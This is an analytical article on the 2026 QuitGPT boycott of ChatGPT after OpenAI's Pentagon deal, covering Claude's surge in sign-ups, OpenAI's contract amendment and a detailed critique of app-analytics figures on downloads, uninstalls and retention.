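The QuitGPT campaign was already running before the Pentagon deal. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes it as decentralised, spreading through Reddit, Instagram and websites where people pledged to give up their paid plans. It had organisers and a spokesperson but no famous founder. According to Bhargava's *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman became one of its leading voices.

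The campaign asked people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel a paid subscription, or tell others about the boycott on social media. In February its main complaint was OpenAI's closeness to the Trump administration. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million in 2025 to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was also screening job applicants' résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* calls the ICE connection tenuous but says it was the last straw for some supporters, as the donation had been for many organisers. The campaign's website also accused ChatGPT of causing mental-health crises and OpenAI's leaders of "lies, deception and recklessness", according to Futurism.

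QuitGPT argued on its site that a boycott could work because ChatGPT was losing market share, its users tended to be young and progressive, and OpenAI was, by the campaign's estimate, losing three times as much as it earned. "We can push OpenAI over the edge," the organisers wrote, and they hoped that other chief executives would then think twice about siding with Trump. ChatGPT was indeed losing market share. But OpenAI could raise money from investors to cover its losses, so a boycott by a few million users would have embarrassed the company but was very unlikely to bring it down.

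The Pentagon deal gave QuitGPT a much simpler message. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) quoted a campaign statement that said Altman had "swooped in and accepted the Pentagon's corrupt deal". The statement said OpenAI had agreed to any lawful use of its technology, "including killer robots and mass surveillance". This was an overstatement, because OpenAI's original contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but also restricted both of those uses, though with gaps that worried lawyers. The operator of the campaign's Instagram account said it gained about 10,000 followers after the news. A spokesperson told The New Arab that students were getting in touch about petitions to make their universities divest from OpenAI.

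Claude was one of several replacements for ChatGPT that QuitGPT suggested. The others were Gemini and three smaller services, Confer, Alpine and Lumo, which it considered more private or open-source. It strongly advised against Grok. Other people wanted specifically to reward Anthropic by choosing its product, which is sometimes called a buycott. A widely shared video appeared to show the words "you give us courage" chalked outside the company's San Francisco offices. People who installed Claude that weekend may have wanted to boycott ChatGPT, reward Anthropic or both, or they may simply have seen the app in the news.

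### How QuitGPT counted its supporters

In February, organisers told TechRadar that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on the website saying they had cancelled or would cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. By early March the campaign claimed 2.5 million, but that figure doesn't measure the same thing.

In mid-February the site already had a broader counter, covering people who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on the website. In March the banner gave a total of more than 2.5 million people who had "taken action as part of the boycott". According to TechRounder, the site described this as an estimate based on website signatures, social media share counts and "credible app usage data". FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* accurately reported the figure as a total of people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the news.

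Unless the campaign removed duplicates, someone who signed the pledge and shared it on both Instagram and X could count as three of the 2.5 million. If that person had never paid for ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost no subscription. The app usage data may also include people who deleted ChatGPT for unrelated reasons, such as a full phone, and had never heard of QuitGPT.

Others soon dropped the qualifications. On 9 March Bhargava wrote that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch to another model. Some months later psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, credited the campaign with getting more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions. Four million would be nearly 8% of the just over 50 million subscribers OpenAI had announced in late February. Nothing in QuitGPT's description of its method supports such a number, and only OpenAI could have checked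 it against actual cancellations. Even 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

The boycott was still real, since analytics firms outside the campaign estimated that ChatGPT deletions rose sharply that Saturday. But the 2.5 million figure is best treated as a rough measure of attention.

### Anthropic's sign-ups, memory import and outages

Anthropic published several statements about its growth within a few days, most of which gave ratios without a starting number. On Sunday 1 March, Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) reported the company's claim that daily sign-ups had tripled since November. The next day, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that they had quadrupled since the start of the year. Çıtak's *Anthropic’s Claude takes top App Store spot after Trump’s federal ban* (2026) reported the company's claims that sign-ups had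 set a record every day that week and that paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026.

By Thursday 5 March, more than a million people were signing up for Claude each day, according to Anthropic. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, attribute the sign-ups to people siding with the company's moral stance. The total is worldwide and includes people who registered on the website without installing the app. It is still far above the app's previous peak, in mid-February, which Appfigures put at 225,000 downloads a day.

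TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store War* (2026) gives a similar figure for downloads alone, about a million a day at the peak, and credits it to Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive. It compares this with roughly 55 million ChatGPT downloads in the previous month, or nearly two million a day. If both figures are roughly right, ChatGPT was still attracting more new users worldwide than Claude was on its best day. Claude led in the United States and a limited number of other countries.

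Anthropic also made switching easier. Chatbots can save details a user has told them, such as a job, a writing style or a food allergy, and use them in later conversations. Longtime ChatGPT users may be reluctant to move to a chatbot that lacks these memories, and Anthropic had just released a feature for importing them into Claude. Lee suggests that the feature may have helped persuade newcomers to pay, though Sensor Tower's data can't show how many of them used it. In March Anthropic also opened Claude's own memory to all users, according to SocialPeta's *Top Mobile App with Maximum Downloads in March 2026*.

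The new users could not always get into Claude. On Monday 2 March, its website and apps failed for about four hours. Carrier Management (2026) reported that complaints on Downdetector, a site where users report outages, peaked at nearly 2,000 at around 6:40 a.m. New York time. Anthropic opened its incident log at 6:49, according to IsDown's copy (2026). The company traced the problem to the website and to logging in and out, and declared the incident over at 10:47.

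Anthropic's incident log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), gives no cause for the outage. The boycott is a plausible one, since Anthropic told reporters that it was dealing with "unprecedented demand", and a surge of new accounts puts most strain on the login systems, which failed. Business customers were reportedly unaffected, but Anthropic wrote in the log at 8:37 a.m. that some functions of the programming interface, which those customers use, were not working either.

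A second incident began at 10:15 that evening and affected the website, the developer platform and Claude Code. Anthropic's *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026) shows that engineers were still investigating almost an hour and a half later. Claude was still first on Apple's US chart on Tuesday.

### OpenAI changes its contract

Altman spent the weekend defending the deal on X, where he invited questions and received thousands. He argued that OpenAI's control over what it built would let it enforce its red lines. Critics replied that he had publicly supported Anthropic's position and then signed the deal Anthropic had turned down. Some of OpenAI's own employees openly questioned the agreement, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

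On Monday Altman conceded in a message to staff, which he then posted on X, that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said he had been trying to calm the conflict, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He did not say that signing the deal had been a mistake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had gone back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract.

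The amendment bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It specifies that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal information bought commercially. The mention of bought information was meant to address a gap in the original contract, which had mentioned only "private information".

This was very close to the promise about commercial data that Anthropic had failed to get three days earlier. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". The official may have been partly right, because if the Pentagon could accept such a limit on Monday, the limit alone can't explain Friday's break. The bad relations between Michael and Amodei probably mattered a good deal.

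The two limits differed because OpenAI's depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". If an analyst bought a month of phone locations for Chicago and had the model search them for a suspected foreign agent, the model would process the movements of perhaps two million residents. The Pentagon could say that it was not deliberately tracking the other residents, and OpenAI would have no obvious answer under the clause. The clause would clearly forbid the analyst from then asking where a particular American protester slept. Anthropic had objected to qualifying phrases in its own drafts for a similar reason.

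Altman also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. This went further than Anthropic, which had been willing to let the NSA use Claude on some classified material. But the contract language that OpenAI published does not include this assurance. OpenAI wrote on its website that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", but Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification" to the existing one, which sounds easier to get. The published amendment added nothing about autonomous weapons. When Axios reported on the amendment, the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not yet formally signed it.

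Reactions differed even among people who knew OpenAI well. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways in which AI could enable legal surveillance. He thought the update dealt with them, but added that people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, was more pessimistic. In TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, she says that layers of secrecy will severely limit what outsiders can learn about military AI in war. Improving the clause's wording does little to change that. The Intercept (2026) judged that OpenAI's muddled messages during the week had raised more doubts about how far it would go for the government.

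Semafor's technology editor argued that the uproar was unnecessary because existing laws and built-in safeguards already dealt with Anthropic's concerns, since domestic surveillance by the Pentagon is illegal. That argument works for wiretapping but not for purchased data, which agencies can often use lawfully. OpenAI had just gone back to close that gap.

### ChatGPT returns to first place

On Thursday 5 March, while Claude was at the top of the App Store, the Pentagon announced that it had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers of language models, but Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

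In a leaked internal note, Amodei attacked OpenAI's conduct and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". He apologised on Thursday. The note made the story less flattering to Anthropic, which until then had mostly looked like the calmer party.

ChatGPT returned to the top of Apple's US chart on Monday 9 March, with Claude second and Gemini third, as 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* reported that day. Claude had been first for all or part of ten calendar days, from the evening of 28 February to the morning of 9 March.

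TBPN Digest says the memo that came out on Wednesday "reset the story" and ended Claude's momentum. This fits the dates poorly, because Claude passed ChatGPT on Google Play that same day and Anthropic was still reporting more than a million sign-ups a day on Thursday. TBPN Digest also says the Super Bowl advertisement lifted Claude only from about 26th to 18th. That contradicts both Anthropic's figure of 42nd, for which it gave a date, and the reports that Claude was in the top ten five days after the game.

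A more mundane possible explanation for Claude's fall from first place is that Apple's chart ranks apps by recent installs, and a person who switches to Claude in protest normally installs it once. To stay first, Claude needed more new American users each day than ChatGPT, which had attracted newcomers steadily for years without help from the news. Once most of the protesters had installed Claude, it was likely to slip even if they all kept using it.

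## What the figures for those days show

News reports repeated a few striking percentages during Claude's ten days at the top. The best known is a 295% rise in US deletions of the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February. That figure comes from Lee's post on Sensor Tower's blog, which also supplied most of the other estimates. PoweredByAI's *Claude’s consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* (2026) gives figures from Appfigures and Similarweb, and Apptopia published its own brief. The firms estimate app use in different ways, so their overlapping figures offer a partial check on each other.

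The percentages in the table are day-over-day changes.

| Firm | Country | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | US | Claude downloads | Fri +37%, Sat +51% |
| Sensor Tower | US | ChatGPT downloads | Fri +14%, Sat −13%, Sun −5% |
| Sensor Tower | US | Gemini downloads | +9% (Fri to Sat) |
| Sensor Tower | US | ChatGPT uninstalls | Sat +295%, Tue +8% |
| Sensor Tower | US | ChatGPT one-star reviews | Sat +775%, Sun +100%, Mon +480% |
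| Sensor Tower | US | Claude daily users | Fri +12%, Sat +5%, Sun +8% |
| Sensor Tower | US | ChatGPT daily users | Sat −13%, Sun −5% |
| Sensor Tower | Worldwide | Claude downloads | Sun and Mon, average +17% |
| Sensor Tower | Worldwide | ChatGPT downloads | Sun −4%, Mon −3% |
| Sensor Tower | Worldwide | Daily users | Mon: Claude +10%, ChatGPT +3% |
| Apptopia | US | Downloads, Sat and Sun | ChatGPT ahead of Claude |
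| Appfigures | US | Downloads on Mon 2 March | Claude 149,000, ChatGPT 124,000 |
| Similarweb | Worldwide | Daily users on Mon 2 March | Claude 11.3 million, ChatGPT 250.5 million |

Lee was writing on Tuesday 3 March, so the 8% for that day is provisional. PoweredByAI doesn't say which countries Similarweb's figures cover, but 250 million daily users would be about three-quarters of the US population, so the figures are almost certainly worldwide.

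### When Claude passed ChatGPT in downloads

Claude passed ChatGPT on Apple's US chart on Saturday 28 February. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude first passed ChatGPT in total US downloads, which include those on Android phones, on Monday 2 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* makes the same distinction, though many other reports treated the two events as one.

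The likely reason for the delay is that ChatGPT was stronger on Android. On Monday, Quiroz-Gutierrez still found ChatGPT second on Google Play and Claude fifth. Suppose that on Saturday 70,000 Americans installed Claude on iPhones and 20,000 on Android phones, while 60,000 installed ChatGPT on iPhones and 65,000 on Android phones. Claude would lead Apple's chart, but ChatGPT would have more total downloads, 125,000 to 90,000.

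By Monday, Appfigures' estimates put Claude ahead by 25,000 downloads, or about 20%. If Claude was still behind on Android that day, its lead on iPhones must have been larger than that.

The firms disagree by a day about when Claude took the lead. DigitalToday, relaying a Business Insider report, says Appfigures had Claude ahead from Sunday 1 March. Apptopia has ChatGPT ahead on Saturday and Sunday, which supports Sensor Tower's date of Monday 2 March. A one-day difference is unsurprising when the two apps' downloads are close and the firms estimate them indirectly. Monday is the safer date, since no firm has ChatGPT ahead that day.

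Appfigures' Monday estimate of 149,000 downloads is at least consistent with its other numbers. According to DigitalToday, the firm counted 1.1 million US downloads of Claude in February, up 240% from January, which implies about 324,000 in January. It also counted 2.1 million for the year so far. That leaves roughly 680,000 for the first four or five days of March, or between 135,000 and 170,000 a day. The Monday estimate is nearly four times Claude's daily average for February. ChatGPT still had 8.7 million US downloads for the year, more than four times Claude's total.

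Anthropic said it was getting more than a million sign-ups a day, O'Brien and Toropin reported that week. That is almost seven times the Appfigures estimate, but Anthropic's figure covers the whole world and includes sign-ups on the website as well as the app.

### How far downloads rose and fell

Claude's US downloads slightly more than doubled between Thursday 26 February and Saturday 28 February. They rose 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday. Because the second rise was measured from Friday's higher total, Saturday's downloads were 2.07 times Thursday's (1.37 × 1.51 = 2.07).

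ChatGPT's downloads changed much less. If Thursday's figure is set at 100, they were 114 on Friday, 99 on Saturday and 94 on Sunday (1.14 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.94). The 13% fall on Saturday, which many reports cited as evidence of the boycott, only brought downloads back to about Thursday's level. By Sunday they were 6% below it.

Lee writes that ChatGPT's download growth was "directly correlated" with news of its Pentagon deal. The timing suggests a link, since OpenAI announced the deal late on Friday and downloads fell on Saturday. But Friday's 14% rise was unusual, and some of the fall may have been downloads returning to normal. Nobody has explained the rise, though a day of headlines about AI and the military may have made people curious about chatbots in general.

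Gemini's US downloads also rose, although Google had no part in the dispute. The increase was 9%, compared with an average daily change of 2% over the previous month. Some of the people who downloaded Gemini may have been leaving ChatGPT, since the boycott's organisers had suggested it as a replacement.

Claude overtook ChatGPT mainly because its own downloads rose so much, and it would probably have taken the lead even without a boycott of ChatGPT. Adding the lost 6% back to Appfigures' estimate for ChatGPT on Monday gives about 132,000 downloads, compared with Claude's 149,000. This figure is approximate because it combines two firms' data, but the gap is fairly wide.

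Lee reports that Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app also rose, by 28% on Friday and a further 25% on Saturday, for a total of 60% over the two days. Lee takes this as a sign of commitment among new users, but the increase could equally include people who already used the free version and started paying that weekend.

### The 295% rise in uninstalls

A 295% rise means that Saturday's deletions were 3.95 times Friday's. Sensor Tower didn't publish Friday's number, so the number of people who deleted ChatGPT can't be calculated from the percentage. Deletions in the U.S. could have risen from 20,000 to 79,000, for example, or from 100,000 to 395,000.

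Lee also reports that average daily deletions from 28 February to 3 March were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days, or three times the usual level. This comparison doesn't depend on whether Friday was unusually quiet. Over the four days, there were about as many deletions as in twelve ordinary days, or eight days' worth more than usual.

The four-day average also suggests that deletions peaked on Saturday. If Friday was a typical day, Saturday's deletions were 3.95 times the usual level, and the next three days must have averaged about 2.7 times that level for the four-day average to be three. Lee's statement that uninstalls "continue to climb" seems to be based on Tuesday's provisional 8% rise.

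Most of the extra deletions probably came from people who already had the app. *App uninstall report* (2025), from the app marketing measurement company AppsFlyer, finds that most uninstalls happen on the first day after installation, so many of the people who delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day will have only just tried it. But ChatGPT had almost the same number of new users on Saturday as on Thursday, so newcomers can't explain why deletions nearly quadrupled.

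The number of people can be estimated very roughly. AppsFlyer's *Uninstalls* reports that Americans remove 48% of Android installs within 30 days for the average app, based on data from August and September 2024. ChatGPT has had 8.7 million US downloads since New Year, or about 140,000 a day. If it lost new users at the average rate, it would see about 67,000 deletions on an ordinary day and a little over half a million in eight ordinary days.

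That estimate could be too high, because ChatGPT probably keeps new users better than the average app does. It could also be too low, because it leaves out everyone who deletes the app after more than 30 days. A figure in the hundreds of thousands seems reasonable. Similarweb estimates that more than 20 million people usually open ChatGPT's app each day, presumably in the United States alone, and half a million would be under 3% of them.

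OpenAI could give a more accurate figure for uninstalls. Google's *View app statistics* explains that developers can see uninstall data for their own Android apps. The iPhone numbers are less complete, since Apple's reports to developers on installs include only people who have agreed to share data. AppsFlyer left iPhones out of its uninstall figures because Apple's iOS 15 and later versions limit such tracking. An outside firm such as Sensor Tower has even less data, so its estimate is better described as "roughly quadrupled" than as a 295% increase.

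### The "typical 9%"

Many reports compare the 295% with a supposedly normal figure of 9%. Lee wrote that ChatGPT "only averaged a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days, where DoD means day-over-day, not Department of Defense. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) said the usual rate was 9% but "now sits at 295 per cent". Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* described daily uninstall rates of around 9% before the deal.

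The 9% figure can't plausibly be the share of ChatGPT's users who delete the app on a normal day, because at that rate only about 6% of any group of users would still have it after a month. The 295% figure can't be a share of users either, since it is over 100%. AppsFlyer uses "uninstall rate" for the share of installs that people remove within 30 days, which is a different measure from Lee's.

The 9% can't mean steady daily growth either. Deletions that grew 9% every day would multiply thirteenfold in 30 days (1.09^30 ≈ 13.3). Lee mentions no such increase, and Lee's other figures rule it out. With that growth, Friday's deletions would have been about 2.7 times the month's daily average, and Saturday's more than ten times. But the four days from Saturday to Tuesday add up to only twelve times that average, so deletions would have had to fall by about 95% on Sunday, at the height of the boycott.

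The 9% is probably an average of daily percentage changes. Suppose 100 people delete an app on Monday, 150 on Tuesday and 100 again on Wednesday. The changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8%, even though deletions are back where they started. Rises count for more in this kind of average because each rise starts from a smaller number than the fall that cancels it. An app with uneven daily deletions can therefore show an average daily increase of 9% for months without losing users any faster.

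The same problem affects Lee's statement that ChatGPT's US downloads had been rising by an average of 2% a day. At that rate, they would have grown by about 80% in a month. Ariel, using Appfigures' worldwide data, found that ChatGPT's downloads were 2% lower in the second week of February than in mid-January.

By Lee's four-day average, deletions were three times their normal level, a large increase for an app as established as ChatGPT. Comparing 295% with 9% misleadingly suggests that they were some 33 times normal.

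### One-star reviews

Lee also reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's US store rose 775% on Saturday. The post includes enough figures to calculate the starting number for reviews, though not for uninstalls. ChatGPT received just over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, 480% more than on Sunday, so Sunday's total was about 860. That was double Saturday's total, which was about 430. Since Saturday's total was 775% higher than Friday's, Friday's was roughly 50.

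So the 775% increase was from about 50 reviews to about 430. Monday's total was about a hundred times Friday's, but the smaller Saturday rise became the headline figure, probably because the percentage was larger. The Philadelphia Inquirer, for instance, gives the 775% figure and adds only that one-star reviews kept growing early in the week.

The five thousand angry reviews ChatGPT received in a day came from fewer than one in 4,000 of its daily US users, if Similarweb's estimate is about right. Leaving a bad review takes less commitment than giving up the product, and a popular post asking people to leave one star could produce thousands of them. But the reviews do show that the anger was still spreading on Monday, two days after deletions had probably peaked. Over the same period, five-star reviews halved, then fell another 42% on Monday.

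### Weekend effects

ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, and another 5% on Sunday, leaving them 17% below Friday's level. But Lee also says that ChatGPT's daily users were down only 2% from the previous week. Both can be true if ChatGPT loses many of its users every weekend, when fewer people are at work or school, and regains them on Monday.

How much of the fall was unusual depends on what the 2% figure compares. It may compare seven-day averages, which a chart in Lee's post uses. If so, and if the whole loss came on Saturday and Sunday, use that weekend was about 7% lower than on the weekend before, which is less than half of the 17% drop that the daily changes suggest.

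Visits to ChatGPT's website fell 16% on Saturday. The only available benchmark for a normal weekend drop is weak. AIgazine, a website that covers AI traffic, mentions a weekend drop of 7.9% for Grok and says that ChatGPT's was larger. If ChatGPT's visits normally fall by at least 8% at the weekend, that accounts for at least half of Saturday's fall.

Lee's weekly website comparison may have a different flaw. It compares Sunday 1 March with Monday 23 February. If Lee used only those two days, ChatGPT's 17% fall is mostly the usual difference between a workday and a Sunday, and Claude's 6% gain is understated. But 23 February may only mark the start of the week that Lee used.

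Claude's US daily users rose on both weekend days, and were 27% higher on Sunday than on Thursday (1.12 × 1.05 × 1.08 = 1.27). Many of Claude's users are software engineers, so one would expect use to drop at the weekend. The rise is therefore stronger evidence that people took up Claude than it would be on weekdays, though allowing for the weekend weakens the evidence that they stopped using ChatGPT.

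A regular weekend effect can't explain the uninstalls on Saturday 28 February. If deletions nearly quadrupled every Saturday and returned to normal every Sunday, the changes on those days would be +295% and −75%. With no change on other days, the average daily change over the week would be about 31%, far above the 9% Lee reports for the previous month.

### The size of the two audiences

Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's app had about 22 times as many daily users as Claude's on 2 March. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. The gap was narrower in the United States, where Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT had 42% of the combined daily users of the seven leading chatbot apps in February and Claude had nearly 4%, a ratio of about 11 to one.

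With a gap of this size, Claude could grow several times faster in percentage terms and still fall further behind in number of users. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose 10% and ChatGPT's rose 3%. If ChatGPT had 60 times as many users as Claude, it gained 18 for every one that Claude gained. At Similarweb's ratio of 22 to one, it gained about seven. Some of these were surely people going back to work after the weekend, but ChatGPT's worldwide audience was plainly not collapsing.

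Claude still grew remarkably fast for an app of its size. Similarweb estimates that it had around 4 million daily users at the start of the year, 5 million at the beginning of February and 11.3 million on 2 March. Even if all 6.3 million people it gained after the beginning of February had abandoned ChatGPT, they would equal only 2.5% of ChatGPT's daily users. Anthropic declined to comment on outside estimates but told PoweredByAI that its daily users had more than tripled since the start of the year. Similarweb's figures show a similar increase, to 2.8 times the number at the start of the year.

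Similarweb estimates that visits to Claude's website rose 43% in February, while visits to ChatGPT's fell 6.5%. PoweredByAI cites these figures to suggest that at least some of Claude's growth came at ChatGPT's expense. But February has three fewer days than January, so a site with steady daily traffic would show a fall of almost 10%. If these are monthly totals, ChatGPT's visits per day rose by about 3.5%, and Claude's by about 58%.

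### Why the firms differ

The firms' figures differ partly because they count different things. Apptopia's ratio covers the United States, where Claude was relatively strong, while Similarweb's covers the world. Lee doesn't define "mobile audience", which could mean the people who use an app in a month rather than on a given day. If Claude's users open their app more often than ChatGPT's do, a monthly ratio would be larger than a daily one.

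Sensor Tower may also have used an earlier period. If ChatGPT had 250.5 million users and Claude one-sixtieth as many, Claude would have had about 4.2 million. That is close to Similarweb's estimate for the start of the year, before Claude's rapid growth in February.

The firms also use different panels of phone users and different models. Sensor Tower combines its own panel with one from data.ai, a competitor it bought in 2024, and in 2025 it introduced a system that merges panel data with statistical models. The resulting errors are probably larger for Claude because panels include fewer of its users. At a ratio of 60 to one, a panel with 6,000 ChatGPT users would include about 100 Claude users, and a 5% rise in Claude's audience would appear as five more people opening the app.

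## How many users stayed (March to December 2026)

Claude lost first place on Apple's US chart on 9 March, but its audience kept growing. Apptopia estimates that Claude's US daily users rose 167% in March, the month after the boycott began. Daily use rose by almost 30% in April, when it should have dropped if most of the people who installed Claude during the boycott had tried it once and left. No firm has published figures that follow the people who arrived that weekend, so what they did can only be inferred from monthly totals, which also include everyone who came later.

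### Daily users in the United States

Apptopia publishes each app's share of the combined US daily users of seven chatbot apps.

| Month (2026) | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | nearly 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |
| May | about 17% | about 38% (inferred) |

The last ChatGPT figure follows from two Apptopia figures for May. Claude's US daily users had risen 1,100% since January, to twelve times as many, and ChatGPT's had fallen 12%.

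ChatGPT lost about 3.3 percentage points of share in February, almost all of it before the boycott. It lost about the same in March and then only 0.6 points in April. So the boycott didn't noticeably speed up a decline that had begun the year before.

An app can also lose share without losing users if its rivals grow. The seven apps' combined daily users rose 5% in March. For every 100 daily users the seven apps had between them in February, Claude gained six or seven, ChatGPT lost one or two, and Grok lost about one. Part of Claude's gain may have come from people who kept using other apps too.

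Claude kept growing after March, by roughly 30% in April and perhaps the same again in May, while the market as a whole shrank slightly. Tom Grant, Apptopia's head of research, said Claude's March looked like "a step function, not a trend line", which was a fair description of that month but not of the two that followed. By May, for every 100 daily users the apps had combined in January, Claude had gained 16 or 17 and ChatGPT had lost five or six. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app, which the boycott did not target, lost about as many daily users as ChatGPT. It started the year with about 10% of the market, and its daily users fell 60%.

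Apptopia's market shares are more useful than the user counts they imply. In March, Apptopia estimated that DeepSeek had 114,000 daily users in the US and a share of about 1%. That would put the whole market at about 11 million daily users and ChatGPT at four to five million, but Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT had more than 20 million.

Apptopia's share figures differ between its briefs. In its January brief, it put ChatGPT's US share at about 35% in December 2025, but in its April brief it reported that March was the first month in which ChatGPT fell below 40%. Apptopia probably changed its method or its set of apps in between, since ChatGPT can hardly have jumped from 35% to 45.3% in a month when the later series shows it losing share. The table uses only the later series, in which Claude had under 2% in December.

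### Downloads after the surge

In April, people were still installing Claude at about ten times the January rate. Appfigures' *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April* estimates 20 million downloads worldwide that month, or about 670,000 a day. That is three times the peak after the Super Bowl, but below the million a day that an Anthropic executive gave for the height of the boycott. Claude was the ninth most downloaded app in the world across Apple's and Google's stores, up from outside the top ten in March.

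Claude still did much better on iPhones than on Android phones. In April it had 10.9 million downloads in Apple's store, 70% as many as ChatGPT, which had 15.5 million. Gemini had 15.4 million. Subtracting the Apple figures from the totals for both stores leaves about 9 million downloads for Claude on Google Play, about a quarter as many as ChatGPT, which had more than 37 million.

ChatGPT's worldwide downloads fell from 55 million in March to 53 million in April, but only because April is a day shorter. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* (2026) puts the daily average at 1.76 million in March and 1.77 million in April. The same firm estimates that the average was about 1.8 million in January. If the boycott reduced worldwide downloads, it did so by 2% or 3%.

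Apptopia's March figures need the same correction. It reports that ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% from February to March, but March is 11% longer, so the daily rate fell slightly.

Claude doesn't seem to have returned to first place on the US chart. In April it was third in Apple's store by worldwide downloads. Hall reported that Meta's Muse replaced ChatGPT in first place in the United States on 18 September. Estimates of Claude's monthly downloads were 16.6 million in July, 17.7 million in August and 22.7 million in October. Each comes from a different firm, so the differences between months mean little, but all are many times the roughly 2 million downloads in January.

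### Who came back

Visits to Claude's website are the best evidence that people stayed. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a report that Similarweb prepared for investors. Monthly visits to claude.ai rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 million and 969 million from May to August.

In August, Claude's website had 111 million unique visitors, 82.5 million of whom had been there before. Visitors came an average of 8.6 times that month. If January's visitors came about as often, there were roughly 24 million. Most of the people returning in August must therefore have first visited after January. Some will have been counted more than once, for example on a phone and a work computer, but that can't plausibly explain a gap of nearly 60 million.

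The plateau in visits after May is less reassuring. Similarweb says unique visitors kept increasing over the summer, so if visits did not, the average visitor was coming less often. The new visitors may have used Claude less often than earlier ones, or some regular users may have moved to the phone app, which was still growing.

Similarweb also estimates retention, the share of new users still using a product after a given time. Six months after their first visit, 45% of new claude.ai users were still visiting, up from 25% in an earlier period. The boycott is very unlikely to have caused this increase. Similarweb's data ends in August 2026, so the last new users it could have tracked for six months arrived in February. It could include those who arrived in March only if it counts the month of arrival as the first of the six.

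Apptopia's churn figures, which measure the share of users an app loses in a month, have a similar limit. Apptopia found that Claude's monthly churn fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026, when ChatGPT's was 25%. If churn stayed at 36%, about a quarter of a group of users would be left after three months. But nearly all of Claude's improvement came before the break with the Pentagon, and people who install an app because it is in the news may well leave faster than those who went looking for it.

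Apptopia's only churn figure for March is 12%, for Claude's "power users", the tenth of users who spend the most time in the app. This group is the least likely to leave. They spent 139 minutes a day in Claude, up from 98 in February, which Grant took as a sign of deepening use. In its January brief, Apptopia had put the same group at 186 minutes in December, so March may have been a partial recovery, though the change in Apptopia's method makes it hard to tell.

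How long newcomers stay depends heavily on how often they use the product at first. Apptopia found that, across all AI apps, half of low-frequency users stopped in any given month, while almost no high-frequency users did. About a quarter of those who had stopped came back each month, mostly as occasional users. On these numbers, someone who installed Claude on 1 March out of annoyance with OpenAI but rarely used it had about an even chance of having dropped AI apps by April, and some chance of being back by the summer. Because Apptopia's figures cover AI apps as a whole, they would not show users leaving Claude to go back to ChatGPT.

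### Whether Claude's users left ChatGPT

Apptopia concluded in June that Claude was "not stealing" ChatGPT's mobile users. In January 58.3% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, and by May 65.8% did. The share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. So most people who started using Claude seem to have kept ChatGPT too.

Many people could still have switched from ChatGPT to Claude despite these percentages. If Claude had 100 users in January and 1,200 in May, in line with its growth in daily users, about 42 of the January users and 410 of the May users did not use ChatGPT. That group would have grown almost tenfold even though its share of Claude's users fell. Presumably some of the 410 had quit ChatGPT and others had never used it.

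The overlap figures also seem inconsistent with Apptopia's daily shares for May. If 3.7% of ChatGPT's users are the same people as 65.8% of Claude's, ChatGPT must have about 18 times as many users as Claude, but the daily shares imply a ratio of little more than two to one. The overlap may be based on monthly users, which would include many people who rarely open ChatGPT, or on users worldwide. These differences may not fully explain an eightfold gap, so the figures are better evidence of a trend towards using both apps than of its exact size.

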